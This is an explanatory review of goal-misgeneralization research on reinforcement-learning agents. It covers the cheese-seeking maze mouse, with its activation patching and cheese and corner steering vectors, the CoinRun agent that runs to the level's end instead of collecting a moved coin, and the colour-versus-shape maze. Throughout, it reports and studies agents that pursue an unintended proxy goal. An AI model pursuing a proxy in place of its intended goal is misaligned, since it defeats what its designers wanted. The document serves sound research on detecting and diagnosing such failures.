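Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network with 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, or 32,768 numbers in all. They compared its activity for the same maze with the cheese in different places. In 11 of the channels, the positive values moved with the cheese. One of these, channel 55, had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. This remained true when the cheese was far outside its training region, as one would expect from a convolutional network.

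To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers patched them, replacing their activations with activations from other mazes. If the channels affect behaviour only by tracking the cheese, a patch from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should change little, while a patch from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse. Across 200 mazes, patches with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

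The 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information. The 40% counts any change of action, so it doesn't mean that the mouse followed the new location 40% of the time. The mouse went to the location in the patch when the patch came from a maze with cheese near the corner, but usually ignored it when the cheese was far from the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese there.

A second measurement gave weaker results. Here they averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes.

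| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, moving the cheese increased the effect only for the tracking channels. But the increase was modest, and Mini and colleagues say the results are weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. The result at the fork may look much stronger because an average over all squares can hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

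They also tried steering the mouse by hand. They set a single number in channel 55 to +5.5 at the position matching some square of the maze, and left the other 32,767 numbers alone. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they used the average probability per step of taking the direct route to a target $t$ steps away:

$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

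In 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, the probability of a correct step toward the target, averaged over all the squares, was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Over a ten-step route, those probabilities give only about a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance, respectively, of walking straight to the target. Placing cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network also tracks cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't capture. The same was true of saws in CoinRun.

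### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues found a simpler way to make the mouse ignore cheese. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square each time. The difference in activity at the halfway layer is what they call the cheese vector. If $A$ is the activity of that layer, $m$ the maze and $c$ the position of the cheese, then

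$$v=A(m,c,\text{start})-A(m,\text{no cheese},\text{start}).$$

They then subtracted $v$ at every later step. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activity the network would have in the same maze without cheese. Elsewhere the match may not be exact, because the mouse's position also changes the activity. Across 100 mazes, subtracting $v$ still greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect of subtracting $v$ did not come from disturbance alone.

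One explanation is that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese in one part of the image. If so, the vector from one maze should work in another maze with the cheese in the same place, and it did. It stopped working when the cheese was more than about two squares from its original position. This would also explain why adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, since a network that already detects the cheese may gain nothing from a stronger signal.

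In some mazes, the mouse with the vector subtracted behaved just as it did when there was no cheese, but in others it behaved differently, so the subtraction must do something besides hiding the cheese.

These experiments also suggest that a mouse that could not detect the cheese might not wander. With the vector subtracted, the mouse usually headed for the top-right region. A mouse that cannot detect cheese and one that is indifferent to it can therefore take the same route here, as they can in CoinRun.

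Alex Turner, who supervised the project, found a similar vector for the corner. Turner compared activity in a normal maze with activity in a version with a path reaching up to the extreme top-right square. Adding the difference made the mouse head for the corner more strongly, and vectors from one maze often worked in others. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The network therefore seems to have separate activity that draws the mouse to the corner, which is some internal evidence for a proxy goal. But subtracting the corner vector did not make the mouse go to the corner less, and Turner could not explain why.

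### From the cheese to a direction

A later analysis of the same network found several channels in the last convolutional layer, just before the dense layers, that appear to represent directions. For example, the mouse goes up when channel 121 is strongly active and right when channel 73 is.

These channels were reliable when the cheese was in its training region. At forks where channel 73 was strongly active, the cheese lay to the right and the mouse went right in 98% of mazes. When the cheese was outside the region, the mouse still went right in 98% of mazes, but right led to the cheese in only 33% and to the corner in 65%. The final layers apparently still turned the channel's activity into a move to the right, even when that led to the corner.

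To test whether these channels cause the mouse's moves, the analyst set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel is the source of the error, because the mouse starts at the bottom left and rarely needs to go up to reach the cheese, so anything that discouraged upward moves would probably have helped.

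Halfway through the network, some channels still follow the cheese wherever it is, but by the last convolutional layer, the channels that drive the mouse's moves often point to the corner. Together, the two analyses suggest that the error arises largely between these layers, as the network turns the positions of things into a direction to walk.

This makes it less likely that untrained weights in the dense layer explain this agent's error. The direction channels had high values only around the mouse, regardless of where the cheese was. During training, the mouse passed through much of the maze on its way to the top right, so the dense layer can read a direction near the mouse using weights that had plenty of training.

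*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of conversion in more detail in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goal squares. Unlike the mouse, this agent has memory. Some of its channels store planned moves, so high activity at a square means the agent will push a box on that square in a particular direction. The network builds these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a plan meets an obstacle, the network prunes the last few steps and tries another route.

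With a network like this, a researcher could test more specifically for a missed object by repainting a goal square and checking whether the network still builds a plan backwards from it. If it doesn't, the planning process has not registered the repainted square. If it does, but the agent then does something else, a failure to register the square does not explain the agent's behavior.

### Does the mouse register the cheese it leaves?

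For the agent trained with the 5×5 region, the evidence is fairly good. It left the cheese in 28.6% of the mazes with a fork, yet its halfway layer tracks cheese all over the maze, and patching shows that this tracking affects its choices. (Researchers disagree about whether to call such a signal a belief about the cheese or part of a motivation to seek it.)

The channels might respond too weakly to the pieces of cheese that the mouse leaves, but the steering experiments are some evidence against this. Mini and colleagues forced a strong response in channel 55 at places far from the route to the corner, and the mouse still often failed to go there. If weak detection in that channel were the whole problem, forcing the response should have solved it. This evidence is limited because a hand-made edit is a poorer signal than real cheese. A more direct check would compare the responses of all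 the tracking channels in mazes where the mouse takes the cheese and mazes where it leaves it.

A rebuilt version of the maze shows that this kind of failure can happen without poor rendering. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents a grid of ones and zeros instead of a picture, with the cheese marked in its own channel, so no object could change colour or shrink out of sight. With standard training, the mouse still went to the usual corner (the top left, in this version) unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When they limited the cheese in these exceptional mazes to an area near the corner, agents with standard training did badly in the test, however large the area was.

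Even with perfect input, though, later layers may not register the cheese, because the network may never learn to use that channel. In another version of the maze, the cheese lay on a dish during training and apart from it in the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the cheese in one input channel and the dish in either one or several. When the dish had one channel, agents went to the cheese fairly reliably, even if few training mazes separated the two. When it had more, agents given standard training went to the dish much more often. A difference in how easily a network can detect two objects during training can therefore lead it to pursue the wrong one later.

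The result for the 5×5 agent may not hold for the mouse that always found its cheese in the corner square. The 5×5 agent had to locate the cheese within its region to earn its reward quickly, so training rewarded it for tracking cheese. The other mouse could earn full reward by going to the corner. Turner tried the cheese vector on agents trained with other regions, and it worked on those that went out of their way for cheese. The agent trained with the single corner square never did so, and the one trained with a 2×2 region rarely did. Subtracting the vector from an agent that already ignores cheese can't show whether its channels track the cheese without affecting its moves or don't respond to cheese at all.

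## CoinRun: the coin that was moved

Safety researchers usually cite CoinRun as a clear example of an agent that learned the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes the agent as having learned "go to the end of the level" instead of learning to collect the coin. Nearly all the published evidence fits that description, but much of it fits equally well with an agent that fails to recognize the coin when it has been moved. A few results hint that both happened in the same network.

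### How often the agent gets a moved coin

The agent touches many moved coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Even the agent that had only found coins at the end of the level ran past moved coins less often than this baseline. This suggests that the agent is more likely to get a coin it can see, and therefore that its network registers at least some moved coins. But the measure counts only runs that miss the coin and reach the end of the level, so it would also fall if the agent died or got stuck more often than the baseline policy.

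*Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same average reward whether the coin in the test was visible or invisible. This is the better comparison because the same agent faced both conditions, and the averages cover ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. The paper concludes that the agent gets moved coins only by chance. An agent would produce this result whether it registered coins but was indifferent to them or didn't register them at all.

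Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for their simple policy. Better survival skills could explain this lead, but chance does not. The researchers tested the agent on 50,000 levels, and if they tested the simple policy on as many, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3 percentage points.

The same paper offers a comparison for the 59%: an agent that does go after moved coins, using a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then moved mostly right through 50 levels with moved coins, without reward information, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. By comparing these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one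 for getting the coin. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each function and chose the one for getting the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version had no human help and pursued the average of the two functions.

The last column gives the share of episodes in which an agent steers to the coin, calculated with the earlier formula using the simple policy as the baseline.

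| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Implied share in which it steered to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple policy | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 8% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 22% |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 36% |

If skill explains part of the standard agent's lead, its true share is below 8%. It clearly seldom steers to the coin.

The ACE agent's final training is also the closest thing in the CoinRun literature to a brief retraining test. It lasted 100,000 steps, 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million, yet the ACE agent got the coin far more often. A network that had to learn to detect coins from nothing would probably need longer. This is some evidence that an agent trained on ordinary levels already detects moved coins but makes little use of them. The evidence is not strong, because the ACE agent's data differed from the standard agent's (it used the last two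 images, with a grey bar showing the action taken), and Armstrong and colleagues did not train a new network for the same 100,000 steps as a control.

*Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, a blog post about the same agents, describes their behaviour in two levels. In one, both agents jumped over the coin while moving right, and only the ACE agent jumped back for it. Since the coin-seeking agent also overshot, overshooting alone doesn't show indifference to the coin. In the other level, the coin lay at an edge with monsters behind it. The ACE agent went straight to the coin, while the standard agent stayed on the left and never approached it. This level is more informative because the coin was ahead of the character, where coins had always been in training. A coin-seeking agent that registered the coin could have ended the level before the monsters became a threat.

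### What a coin-seeker would do at an empty wall

Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent kept jumping against the end wall while the coin was visible behind the character. This is weak evidence about the agent's goal, because coins were never behind the character in training.

In a more careful test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable so that the character could pass through it. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and went through it every time, which puts the true rate above 97% at the 95% confidence level. They conclude that the policy's goal is to move right, not to reach the wall or the coin.

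The test rules out agents that target the wall or the exact spot where coins used to lie, because both would have stopped there. But as explained earlier, even an agent that pursues every coin it registers needs the habit of running right when it registers none. Such an agent will run through a permeable wall and jump against a solid one, so all 114 runs are consistent with it too.

An agent with memory could notice that the coin was missing and go back to look for it. Without memory, even an agent that was seeking the coin would struggle to do this, because its action probabilities depend only on the current frame. Suppose it turned left at the empty wall. After a few seconds the wall would be off the screen, and the frame would resemble any other stretch of level without a coin, where training had taught it to run right. It would run back to the wall, turn again, and keep going back and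 forth near the end of the level.

To search the whole level, such an agent would have to act differently in the same place depending on which way it was travelling, so the picture would have to show its direction. The original version of CoinRun has two small squares in the top-left corner that show the character's horizontal and vertical speed, so a network could learn to keep going left once it was moving left. The Procgen version, which Langosco and colleagues based their tests on, has no such squares, although a network might get the same information from the way the character is drawn. In either version, searching leftwards never earned a reward in training, so training did not encourage it.

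The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows that lack of memory does not by itself cause the failure. Its agent learned with a different algorithm and had a recurrent layer of 256 units, which can carry information from one frame to the next. It still typically ignored coins in the middle of the level and ran to the end. In principle, it could have remembered a coin it had passed or searched for one it hadn't found. But every coin in its training was at the end, so it had no practice at searching either, and its failure to search is weak evidence about its goal.

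The behaviour at the wall therefore cannot show whether the agent registers the coin. The more useful observations concern coins that lie ahead of the character on its route, and for those the best behavioural evidence is the nearly identical reward with visible and invisible coins. (The intention test described earlier classed the coin as unintended, but it assumes that the agent registers the coin.)

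### What the critic responds to

Langosco and colleagues measured how much the coin affected the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. They compared its output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

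If the critic valued coins but the network failed to recognize them in unfamiliar surroundings, a coin in the middle of the level would have no effect on the critic's estimate, but a coin near the end wall, where the surroundings are much like those in training, should still raise it. The coin near the wall had no detectable effect. The agent therefore seems not to have learned to value the coin, even where it was easiest to recognize. The wall had made the coin redundant, because in training both always signalled that the reward was near.

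There are two reasons for caution. First, the critic does not choose actions, so the policy can in principle respond to something that does not affect the critic's estimate. The two visibly diverged in this agent. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, yet the policy kept moving the character right. Second, an average over many images can hide effects that cancel out, for example if the coin raised the estimate in some frames and lowered it in others.

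*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined another agent frame by frame. Its network had a feature that responded strongly to coins, and its critic generally predicted more reward when a coin was in view. It also mistook a background shape beside a wall for a coin, as described earlier. jbkjr (a username) and Langosco placed this same published network in levels with moved coins for *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an early report on the CoinRun experiments. When the agent did not run into the coin by accident, it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, just as their own agent had.

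The network demonstrably detected coins in training but still went past them in the test, so having a coin feature is not enough to make an agent seek coins. This case does not establish whether the feature still worked after the coin was moved.

jbkjr and Langosco used the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to investigate. In levels with moved coins, the attribution maps generally no longer gave the coin any positive value. They then repeated the procedure that sorts the network's activity into features, this time on images with moved coins. In the original analysis, coins had shown up in a single feature. Now they were spread over several, some of which combined coins with buzzsaws and others coins with coloured ground. None of these features seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The post calls the results "somewhat inconclusive" and says that the model appears sensitive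 to the coin in some way.

They also tracked the critic's estimate through one complete run. The estimate may have responded slightly to the coin, but it rose much more when the far wall came into view. A single run is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the results from the 950 images.

### Detection in the lower layers or use in the upper ones

Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, replied to jbkjr and Langosco in the comments on their post. Hilton had no doubt that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, but he raised four points about the internal evidence.

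The most basic problem is that the published network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the test levels came from the Procgen version, which is drawn slightly differently and lacks the speed squares. So the coin's position was not the only thing that changed. The network's coin feature also responded to the white speed square, so removing the squares altered the activity of the feature under investigation. Hilton pointed out that weights for both versions are available, so anyone could separate the effect of the new drawing style from the effect of the moved coin.

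jbkjr and Langosco used the moved-coin levels both to choose the most important features and to measure how much each one contributed to the critic's estimate. The original coin feature might still have contributed something, but too little to be chosen. Hilton suggested choosing the features from ordinary levels and then measuring them in the moved-coin levels.

Hilton also warned that the pictures illustrating each feature can mislead. The method displays the images that activate a feature most strongly, so coins can fill the display even if they add little to the feature's activation. In the original study, every picture for one feature showed a buzzsaw, yet that feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw near them. The pictures for the new features that seemed to mix coins with saws or ground may be misleading in the same way.

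Hilton's remaining point goes to the heart of the diagnosis. If the coin feature contributes less to the critic's estimate when the coin has moved, the lower layers may be responding to the coin less, or the upper layers may be giving that response less importance. The attribution method makes this easy to see. Let $a$ be the activity of the coin feature at one place in the image, $A$ all the activity in that layer, and $F(A)$ the critic's output. The attribution to the coin feature at that place is

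$$a\times\bar g,\qquad \bar g=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}(\alpha A)\,d\alpha .$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average sensitivity of the critic's estimate to the coin feature as the layer's activity rises from zero to its actual value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin adds 3 percentage points to the estimate in an ordinary level and 0.6 in a level where it has moved. The drop could be a failure of detection, in which the feature responds at a fifth of its former strength while the critic remains as sensitive to it as before. It could also be a failure of use, in which the response is unchanged but the sensitivity has fallen to a fifth. Or each could have fallen to about 45% of its former value. Hilton guessed that it was probably a mixture of both failures.

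The attribution maps show only the product of the two numbers. Measuring $a$ separately would only require running the network on an image and reading off the activity, but jbkjr and Langosco did not report it.

Even if a clean measurement showed that the upper layers give the response less importance, the agent would not necessarily have a different goal, because $\bar g$ depends on everything else in the frame. Upper layers that had only ever received a coin signal together with a wall signal might not react to the coin signal alone.

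### Help requests that do not follow the coin

A later study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), also examined the network's internal activity, but to study when an agent should ask for help. The researchers trained a standard agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and an expert agent on levels with moved coins. At each step of the test, the standard agent could act for itself or let the expert choose the action. The researchers wanted it to ask for help when something unfamiliar appeared, such as a coin in the middle of a level.

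In Trinh and colleagues' simplest methods, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty, for instance when no action was clearly the most likely. This improved the results, but the agent asked mostly at the far right wall and rarely when it met the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that no coin is there. That would require the network to detect coins, at least in their usual place. But the agent may also be uncertain because it rarely saw the character pressed against the end wall in training, where the level normally ended at the coin beside it. Comparing the agent's uncertainty at the wall with and without a coin would show which of these matters.

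They next tried an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD, which learns to map ordinary training observations into the smallest possible sphere and treats anything far from the centre as unfamiliar. One version received the raw image, and the other received the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer. The second version performed better, but its requests for help did not correlate with the appearance of the coin. Neither version clearly beat asking at random moments.

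To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two small helpers directly on levels with moved coins. At every step, each helper chose between the standard agent's action and the expert's. One received the raw image and the other the penultimate-layer activity. Both did better than the expert playing alone, but they differed in when they chose the expert's action.

| Information given to the helper | Asked for help with the coin present | Asked for help with the coin absent |
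|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Standard agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representations do not capture the coin's existence. This is the most direct published claim that the CoinRun agent fails to register the coin.

The row for the raw image shows that shrinking the picture to 64×64 pixels does not hide moved coins, because a network trained to find them could do so. If the standard agent misses the coin, its network has lost the information.

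The other row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the helper was trained to earn reward, not to detect coins. It learned to ask for help near ledges, which it could do without detecting a coin. This worked extremely well because coins often lay on ledges in these levels and the expert could see them, so the helper had little to gain from a faint coin signal. Its behaviour shows that it did not use information about the coin, but that information may still have been available. A probe trained to detect whether a coin is present would be a fairer test.

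The helper asked for help more than twice as often when the coin was absent. The two rates would be equal if the penultimate layer carried no information about the coin and frames with and without coins were otherwise alike. Perhaps the frames differ in other ways, such as how close the character is to a ledge. Or perhaps the layer does carry some trace of the coin, and the helper learned to ask less when it was there. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right because it did not use the same frames with the coin added or removed.

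The choice of layer also limits what the result can show. In the cheese maze, channels halfway through the network tracked the cheese throughout the maze, while channels near the end often pointed to the corner. A CoinRun network could likewise detect the coin in its middle layers and lose that information before the penultimate layer. An agent that detects coins but is indifferent to them might produce the same result. The finding is therefore moderate evidence that the coin has little influence on the policy's final layers, but only weak evidence that the network never detects it.

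Members of the same group later extended the work to 19 environments in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). They compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control and found that none was consistently best, which is another reason not to generalize much from one helper's strategy in one game.

### Training with coins in other places

Agents fail much less often if the coin is placed randomly in some of their training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different proportions of these levels and found that 2% was enough to improve the results greatly. One reader of the early report judged from its graph that the failure rate had dropped to about a third. The same reader asked why agents died or got stuck more often as the proportion rose, so the change may also have made them somewhat less skilled.

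*Goal Misgeneralization* widened the range of coin positions used in training instead. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in it. The possible positions were 10% of the level's length apart, so these agents had trained with only three horizontal positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%.

The experiments do not show that the original agent could already see the coin and only lacked a reason to pursue it, because they used new agents trained from the start. Those agents could also have learned to detect the coin during training. If a level takes between 50 and 500 steps, 200 million steps contain between 400,000 and 4 million levels. Two percent of those is between 8,000 and 80,000 levels, which is ample practice at recognizing a coin without a wall beside it.

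The training signal also rewards detecting and seeking together. Let $d$ be the strength of the network's response to a coin away from the wall, and let $w$ be how strongly that response favours approaching it. The coin's influence on the action is roughly $c=wd$. If $J$ is the expected reward, training changes the two quantities in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}=J'(c)\,d,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial d}=J'(c)\,w .$$

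If a network already detects moved coins but gives them no weight, $d$ is large and $w$ is near zero, so training mainly raises $w$. If a network would approach any coin it detected but misses coins away from the wall, $w$ is large and $d$ is near zero, so training mainly raises $d$. Either way, $c$ increases and the agent starts collecting moved coins, so the success rate doesn't show whether detection or weight had been missing.

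The success of the 20% range also fits both accounts. Coins at 80% and 90% of the level usually have no end wall beside them, which would help a network learn to recognize a coin without the wall. An agent running to the end also sometimes misses the reward, which would weaken the habit of running right. Because the picture follows the character, a coin at 80% of the level enters the frame from the right just as a coin at 30% does, so what the agent learns near the end should carry over easily to the rest of the level.

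Varying the training levels will not always be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained on randomly varied grid-world levels could still pursue a proxy. They also proved that an agent can come close to the best average reward while pursuing the proxy, because levels where the proxy and the goal differ can be too rare to affect the average much. They propose minimizing the largest regret instead, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. An agent that ignores the goal object has high regret in those rare levels. Methods built on this idea did better in their experiments, though they did not always find the ideal policy. Like varied levels, these methods would teach an agent to detect and seek the object at the same time.

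### The better-supported explanation and the missing experiment

On balance, the evidence suggests that the agent runs right whether or not there is a coin, and that its network registers coins only weakly and in a way that depends on their surroundings. The evidence is stronger for the proxy goal of running right. Making the coin invisible hardly changes the reward, the standard agent can ignore a coin directly ahead of it, and the critic does not respond to the coin even at the end of the level. The critic's lack of response is the hardest finding to reconcile with an agent that pursues coins but fails to recognize them when they are moved.

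Poor detection is plausible too, but less certain. jbkjr and Langosco's features and the help requests both suggest it, but Hilton's comments and the ledge strategy give good reasons to doubt both pieces of evidence. The two explanations also support each other. When a policy earns full reward by running right, training does little to make the shared layers detect coins reliably, and a network that detects coins poorly is less likely to learn to seek them.

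None of these studies reports how the policy's action probabilities change when only a moved coin is added to a frame. The published network from *Understanding RL Vision* would be a good place to start, since researchers have already located its coin feature. An experimenter could run it in the version of the game it trained on, collect frames with a coin on a ledge ahead of the character, and make a copy of each without the coin. The experimenter would first measure how strongly the coin feature responds to the coin on the ledge compared with a coin beside the end wall. They would then artificially raise the response to the end-wall level and see whether the agent becomes more likely to jump towards the coin.

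| Response to the moved coin | Effect of raising it to the end-wall level | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Agent turns towards the coin | It would pursue the coin but does not detect it well |
| Normal | Raising it is unnecessary, and the agent still runs on | It detects the coin but does not pursue it |
| Weak | Agent still runs on | It detects the coin poorly and would not pursue it anyway |

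The network's upper layers may react to the coin signal only when a wall signal accompanies it, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a section of wall drawn beside the moved coin. The experimenter could also remove the network's coin feature, using the same kind of edit that made it partly blind to buzzsaws, and run the agent on ordinary levels. If its action probabilities near the end of the level barely changed, the coin had probably never guided the policy, even in training.

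## Colour against shape in the maze

In the maze with the yellow line, the agent cannot use location as a proxy for the goal, so the test separates the line's colour from its shape. Langosco and colleagues gave the trained agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. They concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than by shape.

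jbkjr and Langosco had described an earlier version in 2021. That agent trained on a yellow gem, then chose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went to the star. In both versions, the familiar colour beat the familiar shape.

An agent can prefer one object to another only if it detects both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined the experiment in 2023 and found that the agent often could not detect the red line, because shrinking the image had removed it.

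### What the 89% can show

Shrinking hid about half of the lines and a fifth of the gems in the sampled levels. The objects still visible were one to four pixels in size, too small to show much shape. With this many objects hidden, an agent with no preference would reach the gem first in 65% of episodes, as calculated earlier.

The same arithmetic gives predictions for two other agents. One registers both objects and prefers the gem, but goes to the line when only the line is visible. The other does not respond to red lines. The table assumes that lines and gems vanish independently, and that an agent with nothing to aim for is equally likely to reach either object first.

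| What survives the shrinking | Share of levels | Gem first: no preference | Gem first: registers both, prefers the gem | Gem first: does not register red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 40% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gem only | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Line only | 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All levels | 100% | 65% | 85% | 90% |

With 102 trials, the true rate probably lies between about 82% and 94%. That range rules out an indifferent agent but fits the other two, so the original result can't show whether the agent registered the red line and passed over it.

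Langosco and colleagues' counting method also slightly favoured the gem. They left out cases in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, which is sensible in a maze with only one route between any two squares. But they do not mention leaving out the reverse cases, where the gem lies on the only route to the line. If each object blocked the other in a tenth of levels (an invented figure), even an agent with no preference and perfect sight would have reached the gem first in 56% of the cases counted.

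The missing lines also affected training. To earn its reward, the agent often had to find a line it could not see, so it may have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, as well as steering towards yellow. That routine could explain some of its behaviour in the test.

The 2021 version may be better evidence for colour, because the object the agent chose less often was a gem, and gems vanish less often than lines. But jbkjr and Langosco give no percentage for that version, and how often the star vanished is unknown.

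### A cleaner version of the maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built their simplified maze to remove these confusions. It has only 5×5 squares and no border, so each square is about 13 pixels wide in the agent's image and the shapes stay visible. They also redrew the objects, because the original line and gem were slightly different yellows and the original red line had a few yellow pixels on it. They removed the dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. In the test, touching either object ended the episode.

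The researchers measured preference and capability separately. Preference is the share of episodes in which an agent reaches one object before the other. Because agents sometimes touch an object by accident, about 80% counts as a full preference. Capability is the average number of steps an agent takes to reach an object (4 for a trained agent, 96 for random movement). This average can mislead if an agent solves most mazes immediately and gets stuck in the rest, but the researchers rarely saw this.

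With both objects equally easy to see, the first agent they trained still reached the yellow gem before the red line in 81% of episodes, taking four steps on average. Vanishing lines therefore cannot fully explain the original result.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several went to each object equally often and moved just as efficiently.

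When the red line was replaced with a green one, many of the same agents now preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. Agents trained in the same way could therefore appear to follow colour or shape, depending on the seed and the line colour the experimenters happened to choose. With a blue line, the agents preferred the gem, but some became much slower.

An agent that pursues anything yellow should reach the gem in about four steps, whatever else is in the maze. Either the slow agents responded to shape and did not recognize a yellow object with the wrong shape, or they registered the blue line and it disrupted their movements.

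### Four colours in three channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that each agent had learned to find the yellow line mainly through one of the image's colour channels (red, green or blue). The uneven colours of the textured floors made this hard to check, so they trained another 100 agents in mazes with a black background, where the channels are easy to separate.

| Object on black | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
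|---|---|---|---|
| Red (255, 0, 0) | Visible | Absent | Absent |
| Green (0, 255, 0) | Absent | Visible | Absent |
| Blue (0, 0, 255) | Absent | Absent | Visible |
| Yellow (255, 255, 0) | Visible | Visible | Absent |

An agent that finds the yellow line using only the red channel would behave the same in training as one that uses only the green channel, but the two would behave differently in the test.

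| Choice in the test | Agent that relies on red | Agent that relies on green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Registers both, so shape or chance decides | Registers only the gem and goes to it |
| Green line or yellow gem | Registers only the gem and goes to it | Registers both, so shape or chance decides |
| Red line or green line | Goes to the red line | Goes to the green line |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Goes to the gem | Goes to the gem |
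| Blue line or red line | Goes to the red line | Registers neither and searches |

In the first row, the agent that relies on green cannot distinguish the red line from the black background, so it only appears to prefer yellow to red. To the agent that relies on red, a red line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while the gem has a different outline. If this agent is at all sensitive to outlines, it will choose the line.

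The experiments largely fit these predictions. On black backgrounds, the results for the red line and the green line, each against the gem, were much more alike than with textures, which suggests that the textures had caused much of the difference. When the choice was between a red and a green line, roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each. Many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both channels. The simple account doesn't explain why the agents that preferred the red line also became somewhat slower, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the walls or of the mouse might be responsible.

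### How well the channel predicts the choice

If the channels explain the choices, agents that pick the green line over the red line should also pick the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a regression across the agents and found that an agent's choice between the two lines accounts for a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$). They call the relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they expected.

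A simple model shows why the fit might be imperfect. Suppose an agent adds up points for each object: $r$ points if it appears in the red channel, $g$ if it appears in the green channel, and $s$ if it is a line. The red line then scores $r+s$, the green line $g+s$ and the yellow gem $r+g$. The two choices depend on these differences:

$$\text{green line}-\text{red line}=g-r,\qquad \text{gem}-\text{red line}=g-s.$$

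Both differences grow with $g$, so the two preferences tend to increase together. But the second difference also depends on how much the agent responds to shape. If $s$ were the same in every agent and $r$ always fell by as much as $g$ rose, $R^2$ would be 1. If the three weights varied independently and by equal amounts, it would be 0.25. The observed 0.56 lies between these values, which is consistent with real differences in how agents respond to shape.

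One agent, Agent-8894 (named after its random seed), preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would have chosen the gem over the red line, because it could not have seen the red line. In the model, this ranking requires $s>g>r$, so the agent gave more weight to the line shape than to either colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise suggest that it learned about shape and also favoured green.

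Another of their results at first seems to contradict the channel explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Because the line appeared in only one channel, they expected that the agents would not have to choose arbitrarily between channels and would not misgeneralize. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

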